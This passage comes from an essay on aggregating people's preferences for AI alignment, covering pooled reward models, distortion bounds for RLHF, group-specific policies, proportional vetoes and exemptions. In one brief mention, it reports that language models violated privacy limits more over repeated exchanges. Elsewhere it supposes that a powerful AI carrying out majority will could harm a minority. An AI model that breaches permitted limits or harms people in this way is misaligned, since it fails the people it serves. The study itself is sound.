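| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that the majority prefers. Averaging the raters' comparisons then produces much the same result as a majority vote, even though the reward model recorded the minority's votes accurately.

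### Three equal groups of simulated raters

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a pooled reward model loses. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20–35 words, another detailed answers of 60–90 words, and the third technical answers of 40–60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts and followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time.

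Gopinadh and colleagues trained one reward model on all the comparisons, and it correctly predicted 46.9% of choices by raters outside its training data. When they sorted the raters into three clusters by their choices and trained a separate model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%.

| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the pooled model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
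| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the majority and the other two minorities. But the three groups had the same number of raters, so group size can't explain why the pooled model served one of them better.

The pooled model's accuracy is also suspiciously low. For two of the groups, it did worse than guessing, which would get about half the choices right. Some of the improvement probably comes from replacing a poor model with better ones. The test set contained only a quarter of the raters, with perhaps 80 comparisons per group, so each group's score could easily be off by 10 points. The experiment shows that one score can't fit three opposed tastes, which the formula already implies. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much real minorities lose, and nobody trained a language model on the resulting scores.

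### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small language models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The models answered survey questions, and each group scored the answers by how closely they matched its own opinions. In one dataset the groups were countries, and in the other they were American demographic groups, such as Protestants, Republicans and people earning over $100,000.

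A central server combined the groups' scores into one reward in three ways. The first was the plain average, and the second was the minimum, the score of the least satisfied group. The third, APPA, weights each group by how well the model has served it so far. If one group's running score is 0.1 lower than another's, the lower-scoring group gets 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA goes back to the plain average.

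In one task the models predicted what share of a group would choose each answer, and in the other they ranked the answers by popularity. The next table gives some of the results, with the mean score over all groups followed by the score of the worst-served group. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and task | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries, predicting shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
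| Gemma, countries, ranking | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama, countries, ranking | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Gemma, US groups, ranking | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups, ranking | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Srewa and colleagues report that adaptive weights improve the worst-served group's score by up to 28%. The 28% gain came when Gemma ranked answers for countries, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. When the same model did the same task for American groups, the score rose from 0.309 to 0.315. The scores are reported without margins of error, so differences that small may be due to chance.

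Maximising the minimum during training didn't reliably produce the highest minimum, although in social choice theory the minimum rule protects the worst-off member by definition. In all six ranking experiments, the minimum rule served the worst-off group better than the average did, but adaptive weights served it best in four of them. When Gemma predicted shares for countries, the minimum rule was slightly worse than the average even for the worst-off group. Training on one group's score at a time discards information from the other groups, so the model learns more slowly, which may hurt the worst-off group too.

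Gemma's ranking results for countries also show how averaging can leave a group behind. Before this training, the worst-served country had a score of 0.434. Srewa and colleagues first trained the model on the most common answer to each question, which cut that score to 0.329. Further training on the average reward raised the overall score to 0.469, slightly above its original 0.461, but the worst-served country recovered only to 0.359, a loss that the overall score doesn't show.

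These experiments give every country the same weight, whatever its population, so the worst-served country is one with unusual opinions, not necessarily one with few people. The countries' opinions are also partly guesses. Many countries had answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used another model's predictions as the target, both for training and for the final test.

### Is RLHF good for people on average?

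These studies criticise averaging for its effects on particular groups. Other researchers have asked whether RLHF achieves a high average utility across all users, which averaging is supposed to do well. They measure this by distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility they could have had. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to compare voting rules.

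Distortion arises because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose seven people get a utility of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the other three get 0 from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.42 under A and 0.65 under B, but if everybody always votes for the answer they prefer, A gets 70% of the votes. Choosing A gives a distortion of 0.65/0.42, or about 1.55.

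The more consistently people choose, the less their votes reveal about how strongly they feel. In the usual model, the probability that someone chooses the better of two answers depends on the difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how consistently people choose. At β = 1, the seven choose A only 52% of the time because they hardly care, while the three choose B 73% of the time. A then gets 45% of the votes, and B rightly wins. At β = 10, A gets 51% of the votes and wins.

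In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied how bad this can get. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.00 at β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) gets arbitrarily close to it with enough data. NLHF looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of all comparisons. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when users disagree.

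That result makes RLHF look bad even by a utilitarian standard. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards to limit how far extreme scores can drive the training. They also focus on the mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the model tends to give before RLHF.

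The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and both measure how close a method gets to the best average utility. They differ on when RLHF does badly, which is a question of fact. If a developer clips the rewards and collects comparisons of the kinds of answers the model gives, the exponential worst case may be a poor guide to what will happen.

### A good average and a group with nothing

Someone can accept that RLHF does a decent job of aligning models by utilitarian standards and still object to how it treats minorities. Suppose again that seven people want a short answer and three want a long one, and each gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other.

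| How the system answers | Average utility | Utility of each of the three | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Short 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Short half of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Always giving the short answer has a perfect distortion of 1, but the three never get what they want. A population-proportional system, which gives each camp's answer as often as its share of the people, falls 17% short of the best average utility. The ranking reverses if the two systems are judged by proportionality. Both sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the 0 in the first row matters more than the 0.12 of average utility that would be lost by raising it to 0.30.

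A proof of low distortion therefore doesn't resolve a complaint that minorities are served badly, and RLHF may still be decent on average despite the experiments on worst-served groups. In APPA's experiments, plain averaging sometimes gave a higher overall score than the minimum rule but served the least satisfied group worse, as people on either side would expect.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion separately for each group. It compares the average utility a group gets with the average it would get from the fixed mixture of answers best for that group. In the example, a system that always gives short answers has infinite distortion for the three, because their average utility is 0 when it could have been 1.

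The paper's method, GLHF, gives every group at once the guarantee that NLHF gives the population as a whole. This is possible because its answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to. It keeps a preferred mixture of answers for each group and blends the mixtures for a user who belongs to several. The seven can then get short answers and the three long ones.

The guarantee becomes much stronger when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, GLHF can't guarantee more than a single policy for everyone could. The error also depends on how many of the sampled users belong to the group, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs a total sample ten times as large as one that makes up 10%.

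Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The system learned from one simulated comparison per person, based on that person's real ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each group fared. The six overlapping groups included one of everybody and others defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. In a second test, they had a language model simulate people with different backgrounds and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group.

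| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, which uses group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no learning | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Under NLHF, the worst-served group got 78% of the utility it could have had from its best mixture of coffees, compared with 93% under GLHF. Both versions of GLHF use the same learning procedure, so comparing them suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing people's groups.

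Compared with picking a coffee at random, both methods that served everyone alike raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. Those groups would have been better off if the system had learned nothing about anyone's tastes. This didn't happen with the answers about the sky, where a random choice often gave people one of two factually wrong answers.

The coffee study is the clearest evidence here that optimising for a whole population can harm some of its members, because its ratings came from real people. The size of the harm is less certain. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. They also compared GLHF with NLHF, not RLHF, so the figures don't show how a standard reward model would have treated the same groups.

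GLHF avoids the conflict between the average and the minority by not using a single target for all users. This works when each user can get a different answer and the system knows enough about its users to tell the groups apart. It wouldn't help when people have to share one outcome, such as ten people with one heating dial.

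## When should a minority get a veto, an exemption or a target of its own?

Ten people in one room have to share a heating dial. If the office has two rooms, the seven who want 20 can use one and the three who want 80 can use the other, so everyone gets exactly what they want, which no single target can achieve. A second target means the two sides no longer have to share one, whereas taking turns, storable votes and caps on reports change how much say each side has over a shared outcome.

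The drawback is having to run both rooms. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for a similar kind of split in its test of language-model agents that plan trips for groups of simulated travellers. When wishes clash, an agent can ask somebody to compromise or split the group for part of the trip. Splitting it into *K* subgroups loses the agent *K* − 1 points, so a two-way split loses one point, the same as violating one person's mild preference. The penalty is meant to stop agents from splitting a group whenever coordination gets hard, and its size is a design choice. A split on a real trip could deserve a much larger penalty.

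Large groups can afford a second target more easily. Suppose one person wants 80, everyone else wants 20, and the target is the group's average. Giving the dissenter a separate setting reduces the total squared distance between people's preferences and their targets by 3,240 in a group of ten and 3,596 in a group of a thousand. The benefit is nearly the same, but if everyone shares the cost of the second setting equally, each person in the larger group pays a hundredth as much.

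A recommender or language model can often have a separate target for each user with little extra effort. When there is little data on a user, though, it still has to estimate their wishes partly from the group mean.

### When two targets are too few

Suppose 60 people want 0, 37 want 40 and three want 100. The average is 17.8, which is 82.2 points from what the three want. If the group instead sets two targets and each person uses the nearer one, the pair with the smallest total squared distance from what people want is 0 and 44.5. The 60 get what they want and the 37 are only 4.5 points away, but the three are still 55.5 points away, because the second target averages their 100 with the 40 that the 37 want.

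The group could instead give the three a target at 100 and let the other 97 share a target at their average, 15.3. That would raise the total squared distance from 9,990 to about 36,600. A third target would satisfy everybody in this example, but real wishes rarely fall on just three points, so a few people will usually be left unsatisfied.

Squared distance also favours groups that are far from the rest over larger groups. If 60 people wanted 0, 27 wanted 40 and 13 wanted 100, the best pair of targets would be 12.4 and 100. The 13 would have their own target, while the 27 would be 27.6 points from the nearest target.

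*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with three parks. A third of the residents live in a sprawling suburb, and the rest are split equally between two dense districts that are close together. Minimising residents' total distance to their nearest park puts two parks in the suburb and makes the two dense districts share one.

### Who is owed a target

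Chen and colleagues propose a fairness condition based on group size. If *n* people share *k* targets, any group of at least *n*/*k* people has a justified complaint if some other target would be closer for every one of them. A set of targets is fair if no group has such a complaint. In the park example, each dense district holds a third of the residents, so each can claim a park. The condition applies to any large enough set of people, so nobody has to list protected groups in advance.

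With 100 people and two targets, it takes 50 people to claim a target. The 60 people at 0 can therefore insist on a target at 0. The other 40 are too few to claim one, so the condition lets the group put the second target anywhere, even at 1. With three targets the threshold falls to 34, so the 37 people at 40 can claim a target there. The three people at 100 could claim one only if there were at least 34 targets.

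Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a few outliers aren't entitled to a target of their own. That makes sense if the outliers are errors in the data, but not if they are people who really want 100. The condition can also leave much larger groups without a target. If 60% of the people form one cluster and 40% another, and there are two targets, both can end up inside the larger cluster. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a fair solution with a small total distance, which in the running example gives 20 and 80.

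A perfectly fair set of targets doesn't always exist. Chen and colleagues construct a case with six people and three targets in which, whatever the group chooses, two people could both at least halve their distance by switching to another target. Their method draws a circle around every possible target and grows all the circles at the same speed. It chooses a target once its circle contains *n*/*k* people who don't have one yet, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of targets. Under this method, no group of at least *n*/*k* people can find a target that would cut every member's distance by a factor of more than about 2.4.

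*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) points out that this condition doesn't guarantee ten targets to a united group ten times the threshold size. On a dial, the group loses nothing, because people use only the nearest target and a second identical one would be useless to them. The limit also helps minorities, since the 60 people at 0 can't claim more than one target. The missing guarantee would matter more for parks, because they fill up.

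### A veto in proportion to numbers

Even when everyone has to share one outcome, a minority can have the power to block some options. In 1981 Moulin worked out how much of this power each subgroup could have. Roughly, 30% of the people can block 30% of the options. More exactly, if there are *m* options, *k* out of *n* people can block *mk*/*n* of them, rounded up, minus 1 (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*).

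To block an option, the members of a group must all prefer the same alternatives to it, and they must have enough vetoes to strike out everything except those alternatives. Suppose the dial has eleven settings, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Any *k* of ten people then have *k* vetoes. The seven can block a setting if there are at least four others that they all prefer to it, and the three need at least eight such settings.

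| Setting | Settings the seven prefer to it | Settings the three prefer to it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | The three |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | The three |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | The three |
| 30 | 1 | 7 | Nobody |
| 40 | 3 | 6 | Nobody |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | The seven |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | The seven |
| 70 to 100 | 7 to 10 | 0 to 3 | The seven |

The only options that no group can block are 30 and 40. The three can block the median, 20, and the seven can block the midpoint, 50. Moulin called the set of unblockable options the proportional veto core and proved that it always contains at least one option.

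The core often contains several options, so the group needs another rule to choose one. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest that everybody "eats" their least favourite remaining option at the same speed until only one is left. Here the last option is 30, which is also the target under the average rule when everybody exaggerates.

A stronger veto could block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example with two people, one who ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and one who ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Under Moulin's rule, each blocks their last choice and *b* survives. If people could instead join forces against an option even when they preferred different alternatives to it, the two could also block *b*, and no option would be left.

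### What a proportional veto can miss

Because the veto lets a group block a certain number of options, whoever writes the list can weaken it. Suppose the seven offer the ten whole-number settings from 16 to 25, plus 80. The three still have three vetoes, but these cover only 16, 17 and 18. The seven block 80, and the settings that survive are 20, 21 and 22.

Finer steps also change the result. If the dial can take any value from 0 to 100, only settings from 30 to 35 survive. The seven can then block even the average, 38, because they all prefer every setting between 2 and 38 to it, and that range covers more than 30% of the scale.

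Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the veto to statements that a language model drafts for people who disagree. They measure a group's blocking power by how often the model would write each statement. If 99% of its drafts are neutral and 1% insult a minority, any group with more than 1% of the people can block the insults. By contrast, a majority-based voting rule can choose an insulting draft if a slight majority prefers it. But Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people must accept the model's range of drafts as a fair basis for this measure. People would then argue over which model to use instead of which options to list.

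The veto core can also accept options that hardly anybody likes. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) compared rules for deciding which options a society should tolerate, leaving the final choice for later. In one dataset, people judged AI-generated answers to 319 ethical prompts. In 50 cases, accepting every answer that at least half of them approved of let through an answer that some group could have blocked with a proportional veto. A version of the veto core avoided this, but in 52 cases it accepted an answer that fewer than half approved of. In all nine surveys about political elections, it accepted at least one candidate without majority approval.

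Dong and colleagues propose a compromise that compares the number of people trying to block an option with the number who approve of it. If three people object and seven approve, the three can block 3/7 of the options, or about 43%, instead of the 30% they get under Moulin's share. A lone objector among ten can block about 11% instead of 10%. An option also fails if fewer than half of the people approve of it. Moulin's share is the most veto power that never blocks every option, so this stronger version sometimes leaves none. That may be acceptable when a review board decides which medical treatments to permit, but not when a group has to choose a setting for a heating dial.

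### Leaving a choice to one person

With an exemption, the group doesn't decide the matter. Suppose ten colleagues average their views on how sweet one colleague's coffee should be, from 0 to 100. She wants 80 and the other nine want 20, so the average is 26, although nobody else will drink it. Leaving the choice to her makes the others no worse off unless they care what she drinks.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities, but only over permitted actions. If the policy forbids showing salaries to unauthorised staff, the assistant must withhold them from those staff, however many ask. The policy's author decides whom such limits protect, and in the same model a senior user's instructions override a junior's. A system may also fail to respect a written limit. When Yang and colleagues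 tested 26 language models, privacy violations increased over repeated exchanges.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a small exemption can conflict with the very weak requirement that a group shouldn't choose an option if everybody prefers a particular alternative. In his example, a prude and another man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

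Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. The prude's right rules out his reading it, because he would rather it went unread. The other man's right rules out leaving it unread, because he would rather read it himself. The unanimity requirement rules out the other man reading it, because both would rather the prude did. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another.

The conflict arises because each man cares what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the prude would leave the book alone, the other man would read it, and neither would object. They could also agree that the prude will read it and the other man won't, since both prefer that to the reverse, but enforcing this would require someone to check what they read at home. A group that wants exemptions has to decide how much weight to give people's wishes about one another's private choices.

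### Wishes about other people

The plain average gives such wishes full weight. Suppose the three have a room of their own, but all ten people still vote on its temperature. The seven never go in, but they dislike the three and ask for 0. The average is 24, which is 56 points from what the three want. The gap would have been smaller, at 42 points, if the three had shared a room with people who simply preferred it cool.

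Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, asks how a powerful AI system that carried out the will of billions of people would act on wishes to hurt others. Suppose 51% of them agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49%. Any rule that picks the option able to beat every other in a majority vote would pick the one that hurts the 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war discourages a majority that barely cares, but a system that could oppress people without risk would remove that restraint.

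Accounting for how strongly people feel can instead give a few people too much power. Cederborg considers a method that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the options, then adds them up. With 10,000 options, someone who cares about only one of them has a gap of about 100 units between that option and the rest. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 units between the two halves. The first person therefore outweighs almost fifty people like the second, and that number grows as options are added.

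Cederborg also criticises a proposal in which people's delegates bargain as if a random draw would decide when they can't agree. The draw protects minorities, because a majority that ignores them might lose it, but it also rewards threats. In a group of ten, someone who wants to make each of the others lose 100 has a one-in-ten chance of winning the draw, so each of them would give up as much as 10 to avoid that risk, or as much as 100 if the threatened loss is 1,000.

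Cederborg argues that everyone needs a meaningful say over wishes that concern them. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants an AI system to make him stop liking it. A system that does what the group wants would change Dave, whereas giving him a say over wishes about himself would prevent this. Cederborg concludes that no system can both do what a group wants and give its members this protection.

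The example shows that the two can conflict, but it assumes that nobody has a view on personal autonomy. Most groups include people who do, and the group could adopt an exemption as one of its own aims. It is harder to decide which wishes are about Dave, because a colleague at the next desk may simply want some quiet.

A group can also leave hostile wishes out of the calculation. Harsanyi favoured excluding preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from the sum of utilities. A reply to Cederborg's post objects that any method for combining many people's values has to settle their disagreements, which takes value judgements, so whoever designs the method would be following their own idea of what is good. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that an exemption is neutral. But averaging everything doesn't avoid the problem, because treating a wish to harm someone like a wish for a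 comfortable room is also a value judgement.

### What protection costs

If every person can veto any change, the group may never leave its starting point. Suppose the dial starts at 80. Any one of the three can keep it there, so the minority rules and the seven stay 60 points from what they want. A proportional veto prevents this because the seven can block 80. In very large groups, a rule that permits only changes that harm nobody may permit nothing. Cederborg points out that any action by a powerful AI system, including doing nothing, would make things worse for someone.

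A party with a veto may use it only to block deals that would harm it. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models played 60 games under a unanimity rule, once with each of two versions of the displayed information. Of the 120 offers, 83 would have harmed the party whose consent was needed, and that party rejected them all. The other 37 would have benefited everyone, and all passed. Agreements failed because the proposers made bad offers. One version of the display led to a good deal in 31 games and the other in 6, so better information may prevent some deadlocks.

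A veto can affect a decision even when nobody uses it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models consensus decisions in which a proposer may weaken a proposal because a stronger one would provoke a veto. The record then shows agreement, so counting vetoes understates the effect of having a veto.

Special treatment for small groups gives people a reason to form one. Suppose the group triples the weight of any camp of three or fewer people. If everyone reports honestly, the minority of three raises the average to 53.75. But if three of the seven people in the majority claim to want 0, they also get triple weight, and the target falls to 36.4. If everybody joins a small camp, the extra weight cancels out. A proportional veto avoids this problem in the eleven-setting example, because each person adds exactly one veto whatever the size of their camp.

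### Matching the protection to the decision

Separate targets suit decisions where different people can use different outcomes and providing another outcome is cheap. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a buffet, where each group needs some food it likes and people can ignore the dishes they dislike.

A veto is more useful when everyone has to live with the whole result. If a university department adopts ten binding rules for supervising PhD students, nobody can ignore the ones they object to. Aziz and colleagues argue that limiting the number of adopted rules that each group strongly opposes may then matter more than including some that it likes. The same applies to spending cuts, since a person's preferred cut is only the one that hurts them least.

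The case for a veto also depends on what happens when people find the result unacceptable. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 who rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If the options are ways to settle an armed dispute, choosing *a* is unlikely to stop the violence, because 40% of the people rank it last. If the options are candidates for president, the majority would constantly oppose *b*, which is a reason to choose *a*.

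Exemptions are easiest to justify when a choice mainly affects one person and others object only because they disapprove of it. Everyone feels the temperature set on a shared thermostat, so the three can't claim it as a private matter, but they could have heaters at their own desks. Someone who gets ill in the cold has a stronger claim to veto low settings than someone who just prefers a warm room, and the group can ask for medical evidence before granting the veto.
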